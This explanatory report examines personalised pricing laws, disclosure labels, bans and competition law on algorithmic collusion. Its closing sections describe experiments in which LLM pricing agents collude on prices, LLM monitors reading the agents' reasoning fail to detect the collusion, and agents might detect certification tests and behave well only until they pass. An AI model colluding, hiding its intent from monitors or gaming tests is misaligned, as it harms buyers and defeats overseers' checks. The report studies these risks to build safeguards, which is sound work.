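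People who ask a company for their data may not get a full answer. The privacy group noyb reports in its *Digital Omnibus reality check* that companies failed to answer 83.5 per cent of access requests properly, though the requests it sees may go worse than most because it brings complaints against companies. An incomplete answer can leave a person unable to tell how a company used her data, let alone whether it affected her price.

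### Individual rights or group-level oversight?

Some critics think individual rights are poorly suited to this kind of harm, even when people use them. A lender's software finds patterns in many borrowers' data and applies them to similar people. One person's browsing history can therefore help raise a stranger's interest rate, and the stranger has no right to correct or withhold someone else's data. Disclosure rules rely on borrowers to look for better terms, so they do little for a borrower the software singled out because she rarely compares offers. These critics argue that borrowers need collective control over the data, because a right to contest a single loan leaves the lender's power intact.

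The TUC, the UK's trade union federation, similarly complains that workers on dynamic pay cannot see, influence or meaningfully challenge the processes that set their incomes, "either individually or collectively". Yet the study by Binns and colleagues, which the TUC calls the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the UK, depended on Uber drivers' individual rights to their data. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) describes the study as the first large-scale audit of algorithmic pay to use rights under the GDPR.

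Individual requests can expose a pattern if someone combines them. One driver's records alone could have been misleading, since some drivers earned more per hour after the change. The drivers also needed help from a campaigning organisation and a team of researchers, and Uber still rejected the findings.

A regulator with the power to demand records can avoid much of that work. Coots and colleagues needed the lender's risk variables and repayment records to tell that it had probably overcharged women. No borrower could have discovered this from her own loan. They also warn that audits which adjust for only some of a lender's variables can overstate or understate discrimination. A regulator might also demand the risk scores, which the lender withheld from the researchers.

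Group-level oversight can also be much cheaper. Reviewing all 10,000 of lender B's loans at $40 each would cost $400,000, although every overcharge had the same cause. Someone who found the unjustified half point in the pricing formula could remove it for all 6,000 borrowers at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes dividing oversight between individual cases and the whole system. In its hiring example, the person handling an application can ignore the software's evaluation and judge the applicant herself, while others look for problems across the whole system and can switch the software off.

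Individual review is still the better way to find a rare, severe mistake. Suppose an insurer charges 10,000 customers $3,000 each, except one man, who pays $9,000 because his file contains someone else's diagnosis. His premium raises the average by 60 cents, which no comparison of groups would detect. He knows something is wrong and has a strong reason to complain, and a reviewer can find the mistake in his file and correct it without changing anyone else's premium.

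## What do bans and disclosure rules on personal prices achieve?

Some newer laws regulate the personal price itself, so a shopper does not have to show that anyone refused her anything. Disclosure rules allow personal prices if the seller says it uses them. Bans forbid them, usually with exceptions for discounts. Most of these laws are new or not yet in force, so for now their likely effects are easier to judge from their wording than from their results.

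Suppose a supermarket's software quotes one shopper $5.40 for a box of cereal that others can buy for $5.00, because it predicts that she won't compare prices. She can still buy the cereal, so the laws on automated decisions don't protect her.

### Labels on personal prices

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. A seller that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price must display the words "this price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", according to *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a survey of state laws by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A seller that omits the label faces a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026).

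The supermarket can therefore charge $5.40 as long as it adds the label. The shopper would not learn that other people pay $5.00, or which of her data raised the price. A customer whose data lowered his price to $4.60 would see the same label.

Since May 2022, EU law has similarly required sellers to tell people who buy online or otherwise at a distance if the price was "personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". Since June 2026 the duty has also covered financial services sold at a distance, but it does not cover passenger transport, such as train journeys. Rott (2021), in *Personalised pricing in essential markets*, points out that the duty helps only customers who can switch to a seller that does not personalise prices. He also thinks it probably prevents EU countries from banning personalised prices, because the directive that contains it sets a standard that national laws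 may not exceed.

Shoppers may not react to disclosures of personalised prices even when sellers display them. In a laboratory experiment in Ireland and Chile that the OECD published in 2021, many participants struggled to notice or understand the disclosures, which did little to change what they bought.

Sellers may react to disclosure rules more than shoppers do, by giving up personal prices to avoid an embarrassing label. Only 5 per cent of Americans believed that companies use personal prices to lower costs, according to a poll distributed by a trade union that opposes the practice and reported in *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* (Novak, 2026). Even a shop that uses personal data only for discounts would therefore have reason to fear New York's label, and might drop the discounts.

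Connecticut's label avoids this problem. Businesses that the state's ban does not cover will have to write "this price was increased using your personal data" when they personalise a price online, unless they use the data to give a discount. Shoppers would at least learn which way their data had moved the price. However, a seller can omit the label if it charges the "bona fide market price", and a hotel or airline whose prices change every hour could easily argue that whatever it charged was the market price.

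In August 2026, the FTC proposed a national version that would require businesses that personalise prices to disclose this "clearly and conspicuously" and name the types of data they use (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*, Associated Press). That is more than New York's label requires. But the proposal is a statement of how the FTC would enforce existing law, so the agency would still have to prove in each case that the seller had acted unfairly or deceptively. The agency also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of that law.

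The proposal drew a range of complaints during the comment period. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, told the FTC to withdraw it for lack of evidence of "a widespread problem", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026). NetChoice is right that there is little public evidence of consumer businesses using personal data to set base prices, but if the practice is rare, few companies would have to disclose anything.

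Advertising groups said the FTC's proposal would create "confusion and uncertainty" (MediaPost's *FTC Personalized Pricing Disclosure Too Vague, Ad Industry Says* (2026)). They have a point, because people disagree about what a personalised price is. The definition in WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) includes special offers and promotions, so a shop that emails coupons to lapsed customers would count as personalising its prices. Consumer advocates called disclosure a first step but not enough (Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026)).

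### What the bans cover

Maryland's ban took effect in October 2026, and New Jersey's starts in August 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), lists Connecticut's as starting in February 2027, but Greenberg Traurig cites a later act that sets the start in July. Seattle adopted a ban in October 2026. New York City's council passed another on 12 November by 44 votes to 5 (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*).

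The table shows what happens if a seller uses personal data to charge one customer 8 per cent more than others.

| Rule | Cereal at a large supermarket | Shampoo at the same supermarket | A taxi ride booked in an app |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State's 2025 Act | Legal with a label | Legal with a label | Legal with a label |
| EU disclosure duty | Legal; disclosure if bought online | Legal; disclosure if bought online | Legal; no disclosure |
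| Maryland | Illegal | Not covered | Not covered |
| Connecticut | Illegal | Illegal | Legal with a label |
| New Jersey | Illegal | Illegal | Not covered |
| New York City's bill | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

Maryland's law covers only food that is exempt from sales tax and sold by delivery services or shops of at least 15,000 square feet. New Jersey's law applies to any seller of "groceries and other foodstuffs", which include shampoo, kitchen roll and dog food. Connecticut's ban covers shops in general but not most services. New York City's bill has the widest scope. According to *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that testified for the bill, it defines surveillance pricing as using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same good or service.

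Even for cereal, the supermarket may have ways around Maryland's ban. The law forbids using personal data to set a higher price for a single consumer, and lawmakers dropped wording that would have extended this to groups. If the software puts the shopper in a segment of 5,000 busy parents and quotes them all $5.40, the supermarket could argue that it has not set a price for a single consumer. It may also charge a personal price to a customer who has agreed to share her data in return for that price. Novak reports that activists called the law basically toothless.

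A rule against higher prices also needs a baseline, which the seller partly controls. The supermarket could print $5.40 on the shelf and send a 40-cent coupon to everyone except the shopper. She would pay the same as before, but the difference would now be a missed discount instead of a higher price. Maryland exempts promotional offers, so this would probably be legal there. In Connecticut, the supermarket would have to post the discount and its terms prominently.

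New Jersey's stricter law forbids using personal data to raise or lower the price of groceries. It exempts a discount only if the conditions are public and the seller applies them uniformly, or if the discount belongs to a loyalty programme with uniform terms that customers choose to join. The supermarket could still give students 40 cents off, but not shoppers its software expects to shop elsewhere, because it would have to publish that condition and those shoppers could then ask for the coupon themselves. A seller that uses personal data for a permitted discount needs the customer's consent to use that data for anything else.

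### What is a 40-cent loss worth?

Only New Jersey lets shoppers sue. Maryland and Connecticut leave enforcement to their attorneys general, and in New York City the consumer protection department would impose the fines.

New Jersey's consumer fraud law awards three times the loss, plus legal fees. But FPF notes that it is unclear how a court would calculate the loss from a personal price. The amount depends on the baseline, as some invented figures for the cereal show.

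| Baseline | Price | Loss | Three times the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What other shoppers paid | $5.00 | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| What the software would have quoted without her data | $5.10 | $0.30 | $0.90 |
| What the supermarket would have charged everyone if it could not personalise | $5.15 | $0.25 | $0.75 |

A court can read other shoppers' prices off receipts. Someone would have to rerun the software without the shopper's data, as GEICO did with credit scores, to find the price she would otherwise have been charged. The third baseline comes closest to measuring her loss from the supermarket's violation, but an economist would have to estimate it, and the supermarket would hire another economist to dispute the estimate.

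No shopper will sue over $1.20, but if 100,000 shoppers could join a single case, they could claim $120,000, and the potential fees would give a lawyer a reason to take it.

Fines don't require measuring anyone's loss. New York City's would be up to $1,000 per violation, or 2,500 times the overcharge on the cereal. If the city always imposed the maximum, the mark-up would be profitable only if the chance of a fine was below 1 in 2,500. Maryland's deterrent is much weaker, because its attorney general must first give the seller 45 days to correct the violation, and a seller that does so in time avoids enforcement for that violation. A supermarket that had overcharged on 100,000 boxes could switch off the software and, under this law, keep the $40,000.

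### Bills that have not become law

New York State may soon replace its label with a ban. The legislature passed the One Fair Price Act on 4 June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on it. She had not signed it by mid-November, when Smalley reported that advocates feared she would weaken it by demanding changes. If she signs at the deadline, the ban will start in late June 2027.

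The bill covers almost all goods and services. According to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026), its exceptions include some insurance activities, pricing based on creditworthiness, and discounts open to everyone who meets their disclosed conditions. The bill would also forbid businesses from collecting or sharing personal data in order to personalise prices. Penalties would rise to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, or the profit from the violation if that is larger. Negotiators removed a right for individuals to sue.

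Unusually for this group of laws, the bill also covers prices that change for everyone. A business whose algorithm changes prices more than once a day would have to disclose this, how often prices may change, and what affects them. Shoppers would learn that a price might change later that day, but not whether it was too high.

California came close to a ban. Both houses passed Assembly Bill 2564, but the Assembly ran out of time to vote on the Senate's version before the deadline of midnight on 31 August. The bill never reached the governor, and supporters will have to try again in the session that opens on 7 December.

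The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act (2026) on 11 November. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would forbid personalised pricing based on profiling only where this is "reasonably likely to cause harm" and the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Sellers would not have to collect extra data to check whether a customer is either. The Commission could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect several countries. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply a year after they enter into force.

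This proposal would not help the cereal shopper, an adult who doesn't compare prices, because the draft counts a person's circumstances as a vulnerability only if they are grave enough to impair her judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that online vulnerability depends on the situation. People respond differently to commercial pressure when they are exhausted, lonely or short of money, and companies can detect this. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had asked in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) for a general rule against pricing based on tracking or profiling, with exceptions.

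Requiring knowledge also weakens the rule, because software can charge vulnerable people more without anyone at the company knowing who they are. A seller is therefore safer under the rule if it avoids finding out who its customers are.

### Britain's ban on loyalty penalties

Britain has regulated one kind of personal price for longer. Home and car insurers used to attract new customers with low premiums and then raise them at each renewal, relying on many people not to switch. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers, found that 6 million policyholders in 2018 were paying well above the usual price for their risk. If they had paid the average, they would have saved £1.2 billion in total, or about £200 each. About a third of those who paid high premiums showed some sign of vulnerability, such as difficulty managing money.

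Since January 2022, an insurer may not quote a renewing customer more than it would quote an equivalent new customer who bought in the same way. It can still charge a riskier driver more. The rule applies whether or not the price is affordable or anyone meant to exploit the customer. The insurer can calculate the new-customer price that sets the limit, and it must report pricing data to the FCA, so the FCA doesn't depend on customers noticing that they have overpaid.

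The rule makes two prices equal but does not set their level. An insurer that charged new customers £200 and an equal number of loyal ones £300 could comply by charging everyone £250. The loyal customers would save £50, and people who used to switch every year would pay £50 more. The FCA expected some of the cheapest introductory deals to disappear.

New customers could lose more than this, because the rule also makes price cuts expensive. Suppose an insurer has 9,000 renewing customers and earns £50 on each policy. If it cut its price for new customers by £20, it could win 1,000 more of them and earn an extra £30,000. But the rule would require it to give renewing customers the same cut, which would cost £180,000, so it doesn't cut the price. If its competitors reason the same way, premiums for everyone could settle above £250.

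Before the rule began, the FCA forecast that it would save customers £4.2 billion over ten years, even allowing for more expensive introductory deals. Comparing premiums before and after 2022 cannot test that forecast, because average car premiums rose by about a quarter in 2023 alone, largely due to higher repair costs. Finding that new and renewing customers now pay the same would show that insurers obey the rule, but customers as a whole save money only if the common price is below the average of the two old ones.

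### Would a ban take away discounts?

Retailers mainly object that bans put discounts at risk. The California Retailers Association called AB 2564 "overly broad" and said it would endanger individual discounts and rewards programmes. Catherine Blakespear, a state senator who supported the bill, replied that companies had offered sales and coupons for most of modern history without surveillance pricing. She said the bill would stop only customised prices that can be inflated "and then artificially discounted".

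Her reply works for student discounts and ordinary sales, but a strict ban would also end some real discounts. If the seller who charged Alice $40 and Beth $80 had to charge them both $60, Beth would save $20 but Alice would probably go without. Under a law like New Jersey's, the seller could keep Alice's discount only if she belonged to a group the seller could name publicly, such as students.

Lawmakers therefore have to choose between a broad exception for discounts, which lets a seller raise the list price and send coupons to everyone but Beth, and a narrow one, which protects Beth at Alice's expense.

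Whether Alice is likely to be poorer than Beth depends on the market. The US Chamber of Commerce argues that tailored prices let people buy products they otherwise couldn't afford, though it gives no data. The smaller businesses at ZipRecruiter did get lower prices. But British insurers' loyalty penalties fell partly on vulnerable people, and borrowers who accept high interest rates are often short of cash. A ban on loyalty penalties is easier to defend on these grounds than a ban on all personal prices.

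Capping personal prices might keep more of their benefit than banning them. At ZipRecruiter, a cap of $499 removed nearly all the estimated loss to customers compared with the best single price. None of the American bans uses a cap. It would be hard to write one into a general law, because somebody would have to choose a cap for every product.

Some people object to personal prices for reasons that such sums leave out. Rott cites studies in which personal prices were unpopular even among people who expected to pay less, although this group disliked them less than others did. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Smalley that shoppers find it "viscerally offensive" to be assessed for their willingness to pay. If people value paying the same as everyone else, a ban can benefit even some of those whose prices go up, although probably not someone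 who can no longer afford the item.

### Free speech

In the US, companies can also challenge these rules under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to dictate what they say. The National Retail Federation sued over New York's label, arguing that it would mislead shoppers into thinking algorithms were harming them. A federal court rejected the challenge in 2025, treating the label as a plain statement of fact, which a state can require fairly easily. Connecticut's label may be just as safe, provided it appears only on prices that went up.

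A ban is in some respects less open to legal challenge than a label, even though it restricts sellers more. In a 2017 case about credit card surcharges, the Supreme Court distinguished laws that limit what a seller may charge, which regulate conduct, from laws on how it may describe its prices, which regulate speech. A ban on charging the shopper an extra 40 cents appears to regulate conduct. The One Fair Price Act's limits on collecting and sharing data look more vulnerable, since in 2011 the Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of prescription records for marketing.

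### Finding the sellers who break the rules

These rules are also hard to enforce, because a shopper who sees only her own price cannot tell that a label is missing or that a seller is breaking a ban.

People outside a company sometimes discover that it charges customers different prices. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a case brought by California prosecutors, who said its app showed lower prices to customers in the car park than to those inside the shop. Last year a San Francisco news site changed its browser's location and found that people in Phoenix could book the same New York hotel rooms for less. Both examples involve location, which a tester can easily change. Faking years of purchases or a habit of not comparing prices is much harder. New York City's council relied partly on a whistleblower, who said that a ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries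 were low.

Supporters of bans can reply that an attorney general can demand a seller's internal records, as can a shopper's lawyer in New Jersey once a case is under way. If the records show that the software used personal data to set prices, each sale may be a separate violation, so even a company that is unlikely to be caught could owe a very large sum if it is. But an investigator needs some reason to choose one supermarket over another, and a ban alone does not provide one, whereas British insurers' regular reports to the FCA do.

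The supermarket could also obey all of these bans by charging everyone $5.40. The shopper would be no better off, and everybody else would pay 40 cents more. Customers could go to a cheaper shop, unless other shops' software had raised the price too.

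## Can competition law and audits reach algorithmic collusion?

Suppose every supermarket in a city charges $5.40 for a box of cereal that would cost $5.00 in a competitive market. If the managers agreed on that price, they broke the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute. They probably broke no law if each manager saw that the others charged $5.40 and decided not to start a price war, even though shoppers pay the same extra 40 cents.

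### Why the law looks for an agreement

The US Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful". *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that courts have trouble telling tacit collusion apart from independent decisions by sellers who know what their rivals charge. Courts also lack a good remedy. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, accepted that such pricing was undesirable but doubted that a court could make a company ignore how its rivals would respond to its prices.

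US courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but matching prices alone are not enough. Courts also require some evidence that the sellers did not act independently, such as a meeting shortly before they all raised prices.

EU law is similar. It forbids price-fixing agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. But the EU Court of Justice allows each company to adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. EU law also forbids a dominant company from charging unfair prices, though that rarely helps when several sellers charge too much and none dominates the market.

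A pricing algorithm that never communicates with rivals leaves little evidence of an agreement. Whether competition law can address a high price therefore depends on how sellers used the software. Sellers may have agreed to fix prices and used software to carry out the agreement, rivals may have used the same program to set their prices, or each seller's own algorithm may have arrived at the high price independently.

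### People who fix prices with software

Existing law deals fairly easily with human cartels that use software. In 2015 the Justice Department charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, with fixing prices. He had agreed on prices with competing sellers and written code to carry out the agreement, and he pleaded guilty. *Position* (2026), a conference paper on AI agents and collusion, argues that prosecutors could also use current law if two companies' chatbots emailed each other about raising prices together, because the emails would be direct evidence.

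### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage recommends rents to landlords who compete with one another. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's programs drew on landlords' confidential data, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. A landlord's recommended rent could therefore be based partly on what its competitors' tenants had agreed to pay, which may differ from the advertised rents.

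The department also alleged that the programs had built-in rules, called guardrails, that tended to push rents up. It further alleged that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation led to the first lawsuits, reports that one landlord raised rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software. That alone proves little, because rents may have been rising at other buildings too. RealPage says its use of data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

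The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim examined whether rent-setting software helps landlords respond to the market or coordinate with each other. They worked out which management companies had adopted the software and compared their buildings with others in the same market. Adopters raised rents more in booms but also cut them more in downturns, which suggests that the software did help them respond to demand. Calder-Wang and Kim then compared a model in which each landlord maximised its own profit with one in which landlords using the same software maximised their joint profit. The joint-profit model fitted the data better, and it implied that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in adopters' buildings.

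That estimate depends on assumptions, because the economists had to infer landlords' costs and tenants' alternatives. If it is right, a tenant overpaid by about $300 a year.

The legal difficulty was that each landlord had signed a contract with RealPage, not with other landlords. The Justice Department argued that the landlords had nevertheless agreed to share sensitive information and to align their prices, because they adopted software they knew would align them. RealPage settled in November 2025, before a trial could test that argument.

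Courts elsewhere have reached different conclusions about shared software, depending on the facts. In 2025 a US appeals court rejected a claim by guests against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The guests did not allege that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian travel booking system whose operator had messaged travel agencies about a 3 per cent cap on online discounts. The Court held that judges could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in collusion, unless they had distanced themselves from it or had other evidence to the contrary.

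### What the RealPage settlement changed

Under the settlement, RealPage's software may no longer use competing landlords' private data to recommend rents, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. If the software limits how fast rents can rise, it must apply the same limit to how fast they can fall, and each landlord must choose its own limits. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by 18 months.

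RealPage paid no damages to the government and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The case continued against landlords, some of whom have also settled, including the property manager Willow Bridge (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*).

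Renters get money from separate lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 landlords. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover rent paid between October 2018 and November 2025, and the defendants deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). A tenant who overpaid by $25 a month for that whole period would have lost about $2,100. If a million tenants shared the fund equally, each would get at most $360 before legal fees.

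The government's settlement restricts RealPage's data but not the rents that landlords charge. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, called the settlement a sham and told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the government responded to criticism by telling the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem.

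Hepner is right that sellers do not need private data to keep prices high. Sellers in the simulations of pricing algorithms typically saw only their own results and their rivals' posted prices. But landlords who share a program that reads public listings leave less evidence of an agreement than landlords who hand over their leases. In a later filing in the same case, the Justice Department (2026) said that information does not count as private just because a company sells it by subscription.

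### Three state laws on shared software

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. According to Greenberg Traurig, the law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. The law does not define coercion, so courts will have to decide whether, for example, a supplier coerces landlords by making its recommendations tedious to reject.

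AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A plaintiff who alleges a conspiracy no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. She can therefore get far enough to demand the sellers' internal records, but to win she still has to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

Connecticut's law, also in force since January 2026, does not require an agreement. It forbids anyone from setting rents or occupancy levels with software that processes competitors' private data to advise landlords. Software that only publishes combined figures on existing rents, without recommending future ones, remains legal.

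New Jersey's FAIR Act, which takes effect in July 2027, forbids certain kinds of "parallel pricing coordination" in residential rents, including some that involve algorithms and sensitive information. That phrase could cover landlords whose programs have learned to follow one another's prices. But a court might decide that landlords coordinate only if they know they are acting together, which would exclude a landlord who installed a program without thinking about rival landlords.

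| | Does it require an agreement? | Does it require private data? | Could it reach independent algorithms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act | Yes | No | No |
| California's AB 325 | Yes, or coercion | No | No, though lawsuits may get further |
| Connecticut | No | Yes | Only if they use competitors' private data on rents or occupancy |
| New Jersey's FAIR Act | Depends on what counts as coordination | Unclear | Possibly, for rents |

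Under Connecticut's law, the invented landlords who raised every rent from $2,000 to $2,200 could not use software that drew on competitors' private vacancy figures. They could each use their own software to collect the figures from public advertisements, and the 10,000 tenants would still pay $24 million a year more.

US law may already reach some algorithms that act alone. The FTC can challenge "unfair methods of competition", which need not involve an agreement. In its lawsuit against Amazon, the FTC alleges that the company used an algorithm to raise prices where it predicted that other shops would follow. That case would be harder to make against a seller that simply told an AI agent to maximise profit.

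### Auditing a seller's own sales

Hartline and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on finding an agreement. It uses a measure called regret, which in its simplest form is:

regret = average profit the best fixed price would have earned − average profit actually earned

Regret is the profit a seller loses by not choosing better prices, and a seller that competes for customers should not have much of it for long. If it keeps refusing to cut its price when a cut would raise its profit, it may be avoiding a price war.

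Suppose two sellers in different markets each pay $10 for an item and nearly always charge $20. Now and then, each tries a lower price at random.

| Price | Seller A: daily sales | Seller A: daily profit | Seller B: daily sales | Seller B: daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 30 | $300 | 30 | $300 |
| $18 | 45 | $360 | 35 | $280 |
| $16 | 50 | $300 | 45 | $270 |

Sellers A and B both charge $20. Seller A could earn $60 a day more by charging $18, so it fails a test that allows $10 of regret. Seller B could not earn more at any other price, so it passes. The test is therefore consistent with the rule that a high price alone is lawful, and even a monopolist would pass if it charged its most profitable price.

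This simple kind of regret can miss collusion when a seller also personalises prices. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, converted to dollars, two sellers collude at $66. One of them can recognise buyers who would pay no more than $50 and charges them $30. Those extra sales earn so much that no single price would have been more profitable, so the seller has no regret. Hartline and colleagues therefore use calibrated regret, which is measured separately for each price the seller charged. Whenever this seller charged $66, it would have earned more by charging $60, so it fails this test.

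The choice of measure matters because many learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to have low regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) asks whether regulators should restrict which algorithms sellers may use. A general guarantee of low regret would not be enough. Bichler and colleagues tested UCB, a standard method that favours prices that have performed well or been tried rarely. UCB has low regret in a stable market, but a rival that is also learning keeps changing the market. When two UCB sellers competed, their prices stayed 93 per cent of the way from cost to the maximum. By contrast, if both sellers actually have low calibrated regret in that market, their profits must be close to the competitive level.

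Every seller has to take the test. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that one seller can exploit a rival's low-regret algorithm to bring about near-monopoly prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* replies that in such cases the exploiting seller fails the test. In the example where one seller tossed a coin between $5 and $10 and the other settled on $9, the seller charging $9 passes. The coin-tosser fails because it earns $2.50 a day on average but would have earned $8 by always charging $8.

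### What an audit needs and what it gets wrong

An auditor needs to know roughly what each item costs the seller. If seller A's cost could plausibly be $14, its profit would be $180 a day at either $20 or $18, and it would pass the audit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* found the same problem in a simulation where Q-learning sellers charged 18 to 20 per cent more than the competitive price. One seller's regret was 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at a higher cost that the auditor considered plausible. With a limit of 0.006, the auditor would catch the seller only if it knew the seller's cost fairly well. Regulators could require suppliers of pricing software to record the costs that sellers enter, though sellers could enter false costs.

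An auditor also needs to know what would have happened at other prices, which is why sellers A and B sometimes charged $18 or $16. In the original version of the audit, a seller must try every price occasionally. The refined version lets a seller skip some prices, but the auditor then assumes that sales at those prices would have been as high as the data allow. A seller that never tries a low price will therefore find it hard to pass.

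The amount of data required is the biggest practical obstacle. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices and tries each at least 2 per cent of the time, and the auditor sets the regret limit at 5 per cent of the highest price. The formula that guarantees a result with 95 per cent confidence then requires about 1.7 billion pricing decisions. The formula is very conservative, and the simulated audit used a million decisions, but a seller setting one price an hour would take 114 years to make that many.

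A large online shop could collect data much faster by drawing a new price for each visitor. With a million visitors a day, it would reach 1.7 billion draws in under five years. But a fifth of those visitors would see a random price, and Instacart stopped its random price tests after customers objected. A regulator that required shops to prove they are not overcharging could therefore force them to run tests their customers object to.

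Some honest sellers would fail the audit, such as a small shop whose software is still learning or a landlord who keeps the rent low for a tenant he likes. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* accepts that sellers who do not maximise profit can fail, but argues that good algorithms are readily available and a profit-seeking business has no sensible reason to use a bad one. That argument is reasonable for an airline but harsh on a corner shop. Regulators could exempt small sellers and ignore regret that comes from charging too little.

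### Certifying AI agents before they set prices

*Position* proposes testing AI agents before businesses let them make market decisions. Its experiments used a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in a two-seller market, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. Agents told to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average. Those also told to avoid collusion charged $1.90 on average and made less profit, although results varied widely between runs. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions.

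The researchers then changed the model's internal calculations directly. One adjustment lowered the average price to $1.49, and the opposite one raised profits to 78 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Seven language models that read the agents' written reasoning could not reliably identify the colluding agents. An investigator who relied on a seller's instructions or its agent's notes could therefore miss collusion, so *Position* proposes that certifiers judge agents by their prices and profits.

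Under the proposal, certifiers would keep the tests secret and change them often. The tests would pit agents against many kinds of competitor, including copies of themselves and sellers known to collude. Agents would have to price close to the competitive level, not just earn low profits, because prices high enough to drive customers away also lead to low profits. A certificate would apply to a fixed set of instructions and would lapse if the business retrained the agent or added instructions.

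Certification lets the tester design the market and so know the competitive price, but real markets differ from any test. Bichler and colleagues found that the data an agent receives can change its prices, so a certificate for a model in general would be of little use. An agent might also detect the test and price competitively only until it passed, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and cut their emissions only during them. For these reasons, Hartline and colleagues prefer to audit real sales, although by then buyers have already paid any inflated prices.

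### Should algorithms face a stricter rule than people?

There are good reasons not to punish high prices in themselves. A price may be high because a product is scarce, expensive to make or better than its rivals, and high profits encourage other companies to enter the market. Companies also normally respond to each other's prices when they compete. When a petrol station quickly matches a rival's price cut, its customers get cheaper petrol that day, even though the quick response may help to sustain collusion.

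A supermarket manager may lawfully follow a rival's price, so critics could object that her software should be allowed to do the same. *Position* replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is hard for people to sustain and hard for courts to prove, not because it is harmless. If software makes it easy, that reason for tolerance no longer applies. Breyer's objection about remedies is also weaker for software. A court can't make a manager forget a rival's price, but it can order a company not to feed that price to its program. Withholding this information lowered prices in experiments by Bichler and colleagues.

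*Position* goes further and proposes a presumption that a business using an uncertified agent intends to collude. The evidence from real markets does not yet justify this presumption, since it comes mainly from the study of German petrol stations, in which the researchers could not tell whether competing stations shared a supplier.

A narrower first step would be to collect better data. Besides prices, auditors need sales, costs and the probability that the software would have picked each price. A public register of prices does not supply these figures, and regulators do not routinely have them. Regulators could start by requiring large sellers in markets with few competitors to report the figures regularly, as British insurers already do with their premiums.
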